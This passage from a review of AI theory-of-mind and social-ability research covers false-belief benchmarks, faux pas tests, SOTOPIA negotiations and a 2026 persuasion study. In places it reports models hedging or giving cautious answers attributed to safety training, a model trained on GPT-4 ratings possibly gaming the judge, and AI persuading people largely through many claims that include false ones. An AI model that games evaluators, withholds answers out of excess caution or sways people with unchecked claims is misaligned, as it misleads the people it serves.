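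In a reply quoted in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), Kosinski objected that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks. He also made his own test much stricter. In the revised study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), each false-belief story comes with three controls in which the character isn't fooled. In the popcorn task, Sam looks inside the bag, or the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what is in it. Each of the four stories also has a reversed version with the popcorn and chocolate swapped. To solve the task, the model must correctly answer one question about the facts and one about the character's belief for each of the eight stories, 16 questions in all.

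GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds had in earlier studies. The November 2022 model that had solved 90% of the original tasks solved only 20%. That looks like a collapse, but all-or-nothing scoring is harsh. If a model has the same chance p of getting each question right, and its errors are independent, it solves a task with probability p¹⁶:

0.90¹⁶ ≈ 0.19

0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.72

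A model could answer nine in ten questions correctly and still solve only about a fifth of the tasks. The comparison with six-year-olds is also loose, because the children in those studies didn't take this 16-question test.

GPT-4 did well on one of the changes that GPT-3.5 had failed on. When the cousin told Sam to ignore the label, GPT-4 completed the sentence about Sam's belief with "popcorn" 99.6% of the time. According to Kosinski, the developers had trained these models on data collected before September 2021, so GPT-4 can't have learned the right answer from Ullman's 2023 paper during that training.

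### Oat milk, pearls and causal templates

Forty tasks are not many, and writing more by hand is slow. Gandhi and colleagues produced 5,000 test items, called BigToM, from causal templates. These templates set out how people's perceptions shape their beliefs, and how their beliefs and desires together lead them to act. GPT-4 filled in 200 templates with stories, and each template yielded 25 items.

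In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in the true-belief version but not in the false-belief version, and the two are otherwise identical. Gandhi and colleagues gave credit for the false-belief version only if the model also got the true-belief version right, so a model couldn't score well by assuming that everyone is always mistaken.

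The items test three inferences: from what someone perceives to what they believe, from what they perceive to what they will do, and from what they do back to what they believe. The third is inverse planning. In one example of it, a diver called Mei spots an oyster that she thinks contains a pearl. An octopus opens the oyster, which turns out to be empty, and swims off. Mei still dives down to collect the oyster, so she presumably didn't notice.

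When the story stated the character's initial belief and GPT-4 saw no worked example, it got both the true-belief and false-belief versions right for 90% of the stories, whether it was predicting beliefs or actions. When it had to infer beliefs from actions, it got both versions right for only 40%. The other models generally did far worse than guessing on these questions. The 20 people in the comparison group also found them hard, answering 82% correctly in the true-belief version and 72% in the false-belief version.

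On the backward questions, GPT-4's answers often didn't depend on what the person did, which was the only clue. Its separate scores, 62% and 77%, don't look much worse than the human ones. But each question had two possible answers, and the right one was different in the two versions, so these figures imply that GPT-4 gave the same answer to both versions of about 59% of the stories.

### Jill's curtains and the cautious model

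Strachan and colleagues tested a wider range of social understanding. In 2023 they gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B five kinds of test, with 15 separate sessions for each, and compared the models' results with those of about 50 people per test. The people and all three models scored close to the maximum on false beliefs. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, understanding hints, and explaining "strange stories" about things such as misdirection. It did worse than people only on the faux pas test.

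In one of these stories, Jill has just put up new curtains in her new house. Her friend Lisa visits, calls the curtains horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the right answer is no. GPT-4 answered correctly that Jill would be hurt, but tended to reply that it was unclear from the story whether Lisa knew. The GPT models answered that the speaker did know in only two of 349 responses.

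GPT-4's reply is defensible because the story doesn't state whether the friend knew. People answer "no" by abduction, because a friend who knew would hardly have said it and ignorance is therefore the best explanation. GPT-4 might have been unable to make this inference, might have produced several explanations without ranking them, or might have found the best one but not committed to it.

To find out, Strachan and colleagues asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't. GPT-4 now chose "didn't know" every time. A model that gave that answer regardless of the story would have done equally well, so they wrote new stories in which the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, that she did, or neither.

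GPT-4's answers changed with the remark, as people's did, but it was much more hesitant. When the remark was neutral, it was unsure in 42 of 90 responses, compared with 28 of 303 for people. LLaMA2-70B had outscored people on the original faux pas test, but its answers didn't differ between neutral remarks and remarks that implied knowledge. Its high score probably came from a tendency to answer that the speaker didn't know.

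GPT-4 could find the best explanation but tended not to assert it. Strachan and colleagues suggest that this caution came from training meant to stop models from making things up. That seems plausible, but their experiments didn't test it. A test would require comparing models that differ only in whether they had that training.

### Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs

Kosinski's tasks test reasoning about what one person believes about the world. People also keep track of what others think about each other. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024) measures this reasoning by counting the mental states involved, including the reader's own. A reader who works out that Ann thinks Tom believes she wants a biscuit is using fourth-order reasoning, because there are four mental states: the reader's thought, Ann's thought, Tom's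 belief and Ann's desire.

Street and colleagues wrote seven new stories of about 200 words and kept them unpublished so that developers wouldn't train on them. Each story came with ten true-or-false statements about characters' mental states, from second to sixth order, and ten about facts. They collected 29,259 responses from people in the UK, each of whom judged a single statement. Of the five models they tested, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Flan-PaLM did best. The weakest, Google's LaMDA, answered "true" to everything, so it scored 50%.

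| Order | People | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 92.9% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| Fourth | 82.1% | 73.2% | 78.6% |
| Fifth | 98.2% | 82.1% | 76.8% |
| Sixth | 82.1% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

GPT-4's overall score did not differ significantly from the human score. At sixth order, GPT-4 got 52 of 56 answers right and adults got 46. The paper's summary describes this as GPT-4 exceeding adults, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 56 answers came from only 14 statements, each asked under four conditions. People did better at fifth order than at fourth, which suggests that some statements were harder than others, whatever their order.

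In the human column, Street and colleagues counted people as right about a statement if most of them were, so a statement that 51% judged correctly counts the same as one that everybody got right. The majority's answer is usually better than a typical person's, so GPT-4 may have done better against ordinary adults than the table suggests.

GPT-4 did less well on a broader set of tests. *ToMBench* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored 75.3% overall and people scored 86.1%, although GPT-4 did better than people on false-belief stories.

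### Mary and the mouldy crisps

All these tests ask a model to answer questions about minds. In daily life people seldom state what somebody else believes, but they constantly act on it. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested whether models that can identify a person's state of mind also use it. Each of their 1,147 stories has just two sentences. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. The model then answers three questions:

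- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (Pay.)
- Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable? (Yes, because she couldn't have known.)

The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", which a model could use to recognize a theory-of-mind test. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that all three human checkers judged valid in every respect. They tested 21 models, and the table shows four of the older or smaller ones. Random guessing would score 50% on each question.

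| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.2% | 23.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 93.5% | 35.3% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.0% | 40.6% | 22.3% |

These models did worse than guessing, so their errors can't have been merely random. The only wrong answer to the behaviour question is what Mary would do if she knew about the mould, and GPT-4o mini usually gave that answer after correctly stating that she doesn't know. A child would make the same mistake by saying that Sally doesn't know the marble has moved and then pointing to Anne's box. People were more consistent across the three questions.

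Larger models had the same problem. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 all scored above 95% on awareness but at least 30% lower on behaviour. The best behaviour score was 84.1%, from o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

The reason for the gap is uncertain. A text predictor may predict that the mould will affect the story, because stories don't often mention such a detail if no character notices it. On the judgement question, a model trained to give safe advice may also avoid calling it reasonable to buy mouldy food, even if it has correctly inferred that Mary doesn't know about the mould. If so, some wrong answers result from caution, like GPT-4's answers about Lisa.

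In *Position* (2024), Riemer and colleagues go further and argue that existing theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken. They distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what others will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own actions to them. SimpleToM's behaviour question still tests literal theory of mind, because the model only predicts what Mary does.

An invented game shows the difference. A model plays rock-paper-scissors against someone who always plays rock, with 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If the model correctly predicts rock in every round, its literal theory of mind is perfect. But if it goes on choosing its own moves at random, its average score per round is:

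(1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 0) + (1/3 × −1) = 0

Suppose a language model playing rock, paper, scissors predicts that its partner will always play rock. If it used that prediction, it would play paper and score 1 every time. Riemer and colleagues had language models play similar games with very simple partners. They found that a model can be good at predicting its partner's moves (literal performance) and still quite poor at choosing its own (functional performance). They also found the reverse, which means that a model, as is often true of people, can respond well to a partner without being able to say what the partner will do.

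### What changed after GPT-4

By 2025 the newest models had stopped making some of these mistakes. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested models for the "curse of knowledge", where someone's own knowledge distorts their judgement of what another person believes. In its stories, an object is in a red container, but a character has reason to think it is in a blue one. The model has to estimate how likely she is to believe the object is in each container.

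GPT-5 gave the blue container about 100% in every condition, whether it reasoned briefly or at length. GPT-4o gave it 43% in one condition and about 77% in the others. GPT-4o mini gave it 12% to 35% and spread the rest across the other containers, as if asked where the object could be.

Faux pas may still be harder for language models than false beliefs. On one measure in *OmniToM* (2026), GPT-5 scores 89 on false-belief stories and 73 on faux pas stories, its lowest result among seven types. Faux pas are also the weakest type for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scores 79 on them and 96 on false beliefs. People find faux pas difficult too, so these scores don't show that the models are worse than people. In Strachan and colleagues' control stories, people recognised that somebody had said something offensive only 84% of the time.

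Plain false-belief stories of the Sally-Anne type are therefore no longer a useful test of the best models. GPT-5 can also reliably tell that Mary doesn't know about the mould, but it is still much worse at using this knowledge to predict what she does. GPT-5 reasons in steps, as o1-preview does, so the ability to reason in steps doesn't guarantee that a model will apply what it has worked out.

Results on how models act are harder to interpret than results on what they predict. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats it as a general finding that what models say others will do doesn't consistently predict what the models themselves do. But the evidence for this often comes from weak models. For example, *Doing Things with Words* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini struggled to choose suitable actions in simulated scenes, but that model also did badly on the test with the red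 and blue containers. Even GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so the newest of these results may also understate what the best models can do in late 2026.

### Memory, shortcuts, inference and caution

Memorised answers can't explain GPT-4's scores on new stories, although memorisation is the simplest explanation of models' successes on these tests. GPT-4 did no worse on the false-belief and faux pas stories that Strachan and colleagues wrote than on published ones, and it matched people on the unpublished stories that Street and colleagues wrote. A memorised plot might still help. Developers can also train on the altered tests in Ullman's paper, which has been public since 2023, and he apologises in it for making future researchers' work harder.

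Shallow cues explain some of the models' answers. GPT-3.5 seems to have relied on the label in the popcorn stories, because its answer hardly changed when the label became irrelevant. LLaMA2-70B's success with faux pas came at least partly from a bias. Controls are the best way to detect such cues, and GPT-4 passed many of these controls, including the warning from Sam's cousin and the differently worded remarks in the faux pas stories. GPT-4 therefore probably worked out beliefs from the details of a story in many cases, but its answers about the pearl diver show that it didn't do so reliably.

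Some critics think that even a perfect record on these tests wouldn't show that a model reasons about minds. Ullman suspects that a model could learn to cover the space of possible examples so densely that it gets them all right without such reasoning. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend the approach of animal researchers, who try to rule out simpler processes such as learned associations before they credit an animal with theory of mind. No single experiment does this, so the case has to rest on several kinds of evidence.

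Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025), in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, give an example of why behaviour alone can mislead. An observer can't tell whether someone who opens a door for a colleague has worked out what the colleague wants or always opens doors for people. They also describe a program that learned a negotiation game called Coloured Trails from records of human play and did about as well as a program that explicitly modelled the other player's mind.

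A system can do well without theory of mind in a game it has seen people play many times. But van der Meulen and colleagues also cite evidence that people in familiar situations often rely on habits and scripts rather than theory of mind, as the diner does with his waiter. If relying on learned habits is enough to rule out crediting a model with theory of mind, the same standard should rule out a lot of human social behavior.

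### Whether a test for children suits a machine

Kosinski argues that if a model passes the standard tests, either it has theory of mind or the tests don't measure it, in which case psychologists should stop using them on children. Ullman rejects both options, arguing that the same test can be good evidence about a child and poor evidence about a machine because we know other things about how each works. A child has read far less than a language model and can't have picked up the answer from thousands of similar stories.

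The Sally-Anne test is hard for young children partly because they know where the marble is and have to set that knowledge aside. Strachan and colleagues point out that a model has no body and no viewpoint of its own, so the test may not be difficult for it in the same way. If so, a model's pass is less impressive than a four-year-old's.

The results from SimpleToM count against this, at least as a general rule. Models were given the fact that the crisps are mouldy in the first sentence, and many then predicted that Mary would report it. Whatever the cause, they failed to separate what they had been told from what she knew, which is the failure the Sally-Anne test is meant to detect. An unsuitable test can also make a machine look worse, not only better. The original faux pas question measured how readily GPT-4 committed to an answer as much as its understanding of Lisa.

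### Evidence from inside the networks

Looking inside a network could help distinguish inference from habit. A network turns the text of a story into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, that its later stages use. In a method called decoding, researchers record the embeddings for many stories in which they know what a character believes, and use them to train a simple program to tell true beliefs from false ones. They then test the program on new stories. If it still works, the embeddings contain information about the character's belief.

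Kosinski cites work that accurately decoded other people's beliefs from language models' embeddings. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), a review, mentions a related study of true and false beliefs that used materials designed for single-neuron recordings in people. These findings make it less likely that models answer by matching a few words to stock endings, and they support the view that a single network can learn to track beliefs.

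The networks may not store this information in one place, but people don't seem to either. Van der Meulen and colleagues review brain studies and conclude that human theory of mind comes from many processes in many brain regions, and that these vary with the task. Lacking an identifiable "theory of mind module" would therefore not make a network less human-like.

Decoding can find information that has no effect on what a model does. A program might decode from a model's embeddings that Mary is unaware of the mould, even though the model predicts that she will report it. To learn whether the model uses this information, researchers would also have to alter it, as in the test proposed earlier for Ann and her biscuits, and see whether the prediction about Mary's behaviour changes.

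## Social scenes, conversation and joint action, 2023 to 2026

When a language model reads a story about a marble, the writer has already chosen which facts to mention. In a real kitchen, a person has to notice who else is there, what those people are looking at and what they have just put down, and often has to talk to them. Since 2023, researchers have tested AI on videos of people, in role-played negotiations, and in conversations with thousands of real people.

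### What models get from a three-second video

Leyla Isik's group at Johns Hopkins University compared people with more than 350 models on 250 three-second videos of everyday life (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025, *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans*). At least ten people rated each clip on features such as how far apart people were, whether they were communicating or acting jointly, and how pleasant or intense the scene was. The raters agreed quite closely, and Garcia and colleagues treated their agreement as roughly the best score a model could get.

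Each model turned the clips into embeddings but didn't rate them itself. The researchers used 200 of the clips to fit a formula that predicted the average human rating from the embeddings, then tested it on the other 50. This resembles decoding beliefs from language models and has the same limitation, since a model may not use the information that the method finds.

Image models received still frames, and video models received the full clips. Language models received only one-sentence captions, which other people had written after watching the clips. The table gives the correlation with human ratings for the language model with the best average and the image model with the best average.

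| Rating | Language model (reads captions) | Image model (sees frames) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the scene | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Distance between people | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Facing each other | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Communicating | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Acting jointly | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Pleasantness | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Intensity | 0.68 | 0.39 |

The image model did well on where people were and much worse on what they were doing together. For every social or action rating, the best predictor was a language model, even though there were 348 image models, which gave that group far more chances to come first. Video models beat image models on average for communication, pleasantness and intensity, but not for joint action. Larger models didn't generally do better.

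This comparison favors the language models because they were given captions written by a person who had watched the clip. A caption like "two women chat over coffee" reveals that the women are communicating. Garcia and colleagues had asked for descriptions of "actions and interactions" and were surprised that the language models didn't do even better. Shuffling the words in a caption made little difference to most ratings, so the models seem to have relied mainly on which words it contained.

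The results are better evidence about what the vision models lacked. Garcia and colleagues suggest that the usual training tasks don't require a network to represent separate people and objects and how they relate over time, as people do when they reason about a social scene. *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025) proposes, more specifically, that people judge whether two people are interacting from the three-dimensional position of their bodies, and that most vision networks don't capture these positions.

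If training is the problem, different training should help. In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, Garcia and Isik (2025) showed 245 participants three clips at a time and asked them to pick the odd one out, which gave 49,484 judgements about which scenes were alike. They then adjusted less than 2% of the parameters in several vision models to fit the models' embeddings to these judgements. On new clips, the share of variation in people's judgements that the video model V-JEPA 2.1 explained rose from 5.8% to 16.5%. Embeddings of the clips' captions explained 13.4%, and the estimated maximum was 21.3%.

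That maximum is low probably because much of the variation was noise, as the test set had only 368 judgements spread over 637 pairs of clips. Garcia and Isik also trained a model to imitate the captions' embeddings instead of people's judgements, and it reached only 12.3%. The improvement therefore didn't come from learning the captions indirectly.

This supports the view that a single network can learn social perception without a separate part for it. But seeing that two scenes are alike is very different from knowing what the people in them want. The GPT models in the 2025 comparison were from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 generations and were given only captions, so the study doesn't show how well the large multimodal models of late 2026 understand video.

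### Emily and the wine glass

Tianmin Shu, also at Johns Hopkins, has worked on tests of whether AI systems can infer what people in videos want and believe. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has 600 questions about 134 simulated videos of a person looking for things around a home. The system gets a video and a written description, and it needs both to answer some of the questions.

In one video, a woman called Emily walks past a wine glass on a kitchen table, opens a cabinet, closes it and heads towards another. According to the accompanying text, there is a cupcake in the microwave and none in the cabinets. The question is whether she is more likely to be looking for a cupcake or a wine glass. A cupcake is the better answer, though not a certain one, because the video shows that she could see the glass and left it there. The contents of the microwave and cabinets are given only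 in the text.

Jin and colleagues built BIP-ALM, a system that combines inverse planning with a language model. It converts the video and the text into the same kind of simple statements, such as "the apple is in the fridge", and merges them into one account of the scene. For each possible answer, the language model estimates how likely the person would be to take each action if that answer were true. The system multiplies these estimates by the plausibility of the person's belief, given what they have seen, and compares the results, much as Tom did with his hypotheses about Ann and the biscuits.

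The table gives the scores. Guessing would score 50%.

| | Video and text | Text only | Video only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.0% | 82.5% | 68.9% |
| GPT-4 (GPT-4V where there is video) | 44.0% | 48.0% | 46.0% |
| LLaMA 2 alone | not tested | 50.3% | not tested |
| LLaMA 2 in BIP-ALM | 76.7% | 70.5% | 61.2% |

People did best overall with both video and text, but how much the video helped depended on the question. On short questions about true and false beliefs, which are the most like the Sally-Anne test, they scored about 96% with or without the video. On questions about goals, their score fell from 88.5% with both to 74.0% with only the text. A text-only test of false beliefs may therefore miss reasoning about goals, for which people depend more on watching.

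GPT-4V scored 94% when the person in the video had a true belief and 13% when the belief was false, so it was usually answering from the facts rather than from what the person believed. It did worst, at 4%, when somebody opened a container and closed it without taking anything. It tended to conclude that the person wanted something inside, though someone who looks and takes nothing probably doesn't want what is there.

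Adding inverse planning raised LLaMA 2's text-only score by about 20 points. Jin and colleagues also trained the model on simulated household behaviour, which could explain some of the gain. But BIP-ALM still beat GPT-4 when it used small language models without that training, and a video model given extra training on the household data scored no better than chance. The planning procedure therefore probably accounts for much of the gain.

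The test also gave the system a lot of help by supplying possible answers. Apperly and colleagues consider thinking of these the hard part of understanding people. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that researchers had evaluated BIP-ALM only on multiple-choice questions. The same was true of LIMP, a related system for scenes with several people. LIMP also considers whether the people have goals concerning each other and what each believes about the others' goals. It beat BIP-ALM on *MuMA-ToM* (2024), a test of such scenes.

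Later systems also use the language model to generate hypotheses about what somebody might think or want. *AutoToM* does this before it calculates the hypotheses' probabilities. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes a similar division of work, which helped smaller language models most. One explanation is that larger models were already doing some of this reasoning without help.

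By October 2026 AI had caught up with the human scores on MMToM-QA. *Who Knows What* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 95.5% on MMToM-QA and 94.6% on MuMA-ToM with a method called PIP-ToM, which considers what each person in the scene could know. GPT-4o, a much older model, scored 95.0% on MMToM-QA with the same method, compared with 51.0% with a simpler prompting technique called SimToM.

Changing the method raised GPT-4o's score by 44 points. With the better method, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 added half a point, though neither model had much room left to improve. This is decent evidence that an explicit procedure can make up for something an older model doesn't do reliably by itself, but it doesn't show that the newest models need one. The 95% score on videos of people searching for cupcakes also may not carry over to a family argument, where people can want many things besides the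 objects in the room.

### Acting so that others understand

The person in these videos behaves as if nobody is watching. When others are watching, people often choose their actions partly to influence what those others will conclude. For example, someone who wants help carrying a light box might stagger a little to make it look heavy.

In inverse inverse planning, an actor chooses the action that will lead an observer, who is using inverse planning, to the intended conclusion. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* used this method to animate a simple hopping figure that pulls a light box up a hill as if it were heavy. In another experiment, viewers judged animations of a robot meant to be helping, hindering or ignoring someone. The method conveyed helping and hindering significantly better than ordinary planning did. It conveyed indifference no better, perhaps because a robot pursuing its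 own goal already looks indifferent.

Wang and colleagues tested people and the GPT models of the time on both skills in a paper for the 2024 conference of the Cognitive Science Society. In the inverse reasoning task, the participant interprets somebody's behaviour, and in the inverse inverse planning task, the participant has to behave so that somebody else will interpret it correctly. They described performance by its "order", which is roughly the number of times that one person's reasoning about the other is nested inside it. At order 0, a participant doesn't consider the other's reasoning at all. At order 2, a participant allows for the fact that the other person is also reasoning about them. (Street and colleagues counted differently, starting from the reader's own thought.)

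Wang and colleagues concluded that the GPT models showed only order 0, while people reached at least order 2, and that the models tended to use patterns as shortcuts. This result is from 2024 and is now old. GPT-4 got most of Street and colleagues' sixth-order statements right that year, so the models of the time could follow nested beliefs in a story better than they could use them in an unfamiliar task. Riemer and colleagues found the same gap between literal and functional theory of mind in simple games.

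### Negotiating over a sofa

In a conversation, a system has to interpret the other person and decide what to say at the same time. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou and Zhu, 2023) tests this in an environment where language models or people play characters with private goals. In an invented example, Priya wants £200 for her sofa and doesn't want the buyer, Dan, to know that she is moving out tomorrow. Dan hopes to pay £150 and stay on good terms with her, since his sister lives next door.

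A judge then scores each character on seven things: achieving the goal, believability, the relationship, gaining knowledge, keeping secrets, following social rules, and financial benefit. According to *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025), the goal score runs from 0 to 10, but the social rules score runs from −10 to 0. Priya would therefore lose points for breaking a social rule, such as by robbing Dan, but she can't gain any for following the rules.

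Having several scores makes sense, because a negotiator who gets £200 by threatening the buyer hasn't shown much social skill. Averaging them is more questionable, because a model could make up for a poor deal by being friendly and learning a lot about the product.

GPT-4 is the usual judge. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) cites the original study's finding that GPT-4 can stand in for human judges when it scores language models on goals and believability. Relying on GPT-4 becomes riskier when developers train on its scores. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) used GPT-4's ratings as a training signal, and a model trained this way might learn to produce what GPT-4 rates highly instead of learning to negotiate. *SOTOPIA-π* also used human ratings to check its results. Much of the later work on training models for social skill has relied on SOTOPIA alone, so it is hard to know how far the improvements extend beyond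 it.

SOTOPIA's scenes are single meetings, but most relationships consist of many. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* has the same characters meet repeatedly and gives the models a memory of earlier meetings. With a simple form of memory, the models' goal scores declined as the meetings went on, while people continued to do well. If Dan noticed last month that Priya always lowers her price after a pause, he should negotiate better this month, but the models apparently couldn't use such information. This is an early sign of the difficulty Forbus raised about machines that learn alongside people for years. But the result dates from June 2025, and developers have worked hard to improve how models handle long histories.

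### Changing people's minds

The strongest result for AI in a live social task is in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. The AI models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

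The table shows how far each group moved participants towards the position, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

| Persuader | Number of people | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
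| AI | – | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies and had about eight hours of paid preparation, and the best persuader stood to win £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

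A fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. On average, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. The human persuaders' effect on opinions was no longer detectable, and neither was the AI's or the humans' effect on donations.

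### Whether persuasion needs social understanding

Persuasion looks like a good test of social understanding. Suppose Greg opposes a new bus lane because his mother can't walk far and the lane would remove the parking outside her clinic. A persuader who works this out can talk about disabled parking instead of wasting time on air quality.

But a persuader can also win Greg over without understanding him, by making so many points that one happens to be about parking. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply and started almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

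Across the groups of people and versions of the AI, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that making more claims may raise the chance of hitting on the argument a person is most open to, as in Greg's case. Their data can't separate this from other explanations, such as people taking many arguments as a sign of a strong case.

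Other evidence also suggests that tailoring matters less than one might expect. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments with conflicting results. One found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while another found only a small benefit from personalisation.

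The AI's tie with the coached debaters is only weak evidence that it had social understanding, though none of this shows that it lacked it. Even with its length and speed limited, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, compared with the debaters' four or five, so it needed more than twice as many to have the same effect. Participants in the donation experiment rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, but people can feel understood by someone who hasn't understood them. Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that a general sense of having been convinced may have raised some of the ratings.

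Researchers could separate the two explanations by sending Greg the arguments the AI had written for somebody else with the same opinion of the bus lane, edited only enough to make the conversation flow. If he changed his mind just as much, the AI's understanding of Greg in particular would have contributed nothing. Until somebody runs this experiment, persuasion is fairly weak evidence for theory of mind. It is much better evidence that a machine can greatly influence people, whether or not it reasons about them as another person would.

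The setting also favoured the AI, because typing is slow, the participants were strangers, and nobody could see anyone's face. A friend who knows about Greg's mother might need only one sentence, and would know better than a stranger what to say.

### The OECD's scale

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has tried to rate AI's social abilities as a whole instead of one test at a time. Its AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025 as a trial version, compare AI with people in nine areas, including social interaction. Each area has five levels, from abilities that AI has indisputably had for a long time (level 1) to everything that people can do in that area (level 5). The OECD placed AI at level 2 for social interaction.

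That rating describes the AI of November 2024, almost a year before the first of the persuasion experiments. The OECD's standard is also strict, because a system must show most of the abilities at a level consistently and reliably to be placed there. A model that is very good at persuading people by text but forgets what it learned about someone last month might not move up. The scale is therefore slow to reflect a sudden improvement in one skill, but it is closer to what people usually mean by the human level than any single score is.

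The OECD (2026) used the indicators to compare AI's abilities with what different occupations require. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the gap was smallest in office and administrative work and larger in occupations that rely on judgement, social interaction, interpretation or physical work that varies from day to day.

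## Learning unfamiliar tasks, 2019 to 2026

To match people in general, a machine also needs cross-domain learning, the ability to learn unfamiliar things from little experience. A machine could negotiate brilliantly and still need a million examples to learn a new card game. The best-known tests of cross-domain learning are the ARC-AGI benchmarks, three sets of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. The top score on the newest set rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 99.9% in September, and researchers disagree about how much that proves.

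### Intelligence as efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can "buy" as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His definition considers the scope of tasks, how far the system has to generalise beyond what it has seen, the knowledge it starts with (its priors) and its experience. Leaving out the weights he gives to different tasks and levels of skill, the formula is roughly:

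intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

If the cook who had never moved house plans a move as well as a machine that trained on a million moves, she counts as more intelligent, at least on this task, because she needed much less experience to do so.

Nobody can calculate how efficiently a large language model learns a given task, because nobody knows how much of what it has read is relevant to that task. Chollet's benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, tries to limit the relevant knowledge and experience. Its puzzles require only basic knowledge, such as that objects hold together, and each comes with just a few examples.

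*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a short critique written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical problem that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle. Both objections are reasonable, but cross-domain learning depends on efficiency, so a test of efficiency is worth having even if it doesn't measure intelligence as a whole.

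### One puzzle, worked through

Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is an invented puzzle:

- Example 1 has a tall red shape of five squares and a short blue one of three. Only the red shape remains in the output.
- Example 2 has a tall green shape of four squares and a short red one of two. Only the green shape remains.
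- Example 3 has a yellow line five squares tall and a blue block three squares by three. Only the blue block remains.

The new grid has an orange line six squares tall and a green block two squares by four. After the first example, the rule could be to keep the red shape, the taller shape or the one with more squares. The second example rules out red, and the third rules out the taller shape. The rule is probably to keep the shape with more squares, so the answer is the green block, which has eight squares, while the line has six.

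Other rules also fit, such as "keep green if there is any, otherwise keep the shape with more squares", but people hardly notice them. Finding the rule takes induction from the examples and some abduction to choose among the rules that fit, and applying it takes deduction.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

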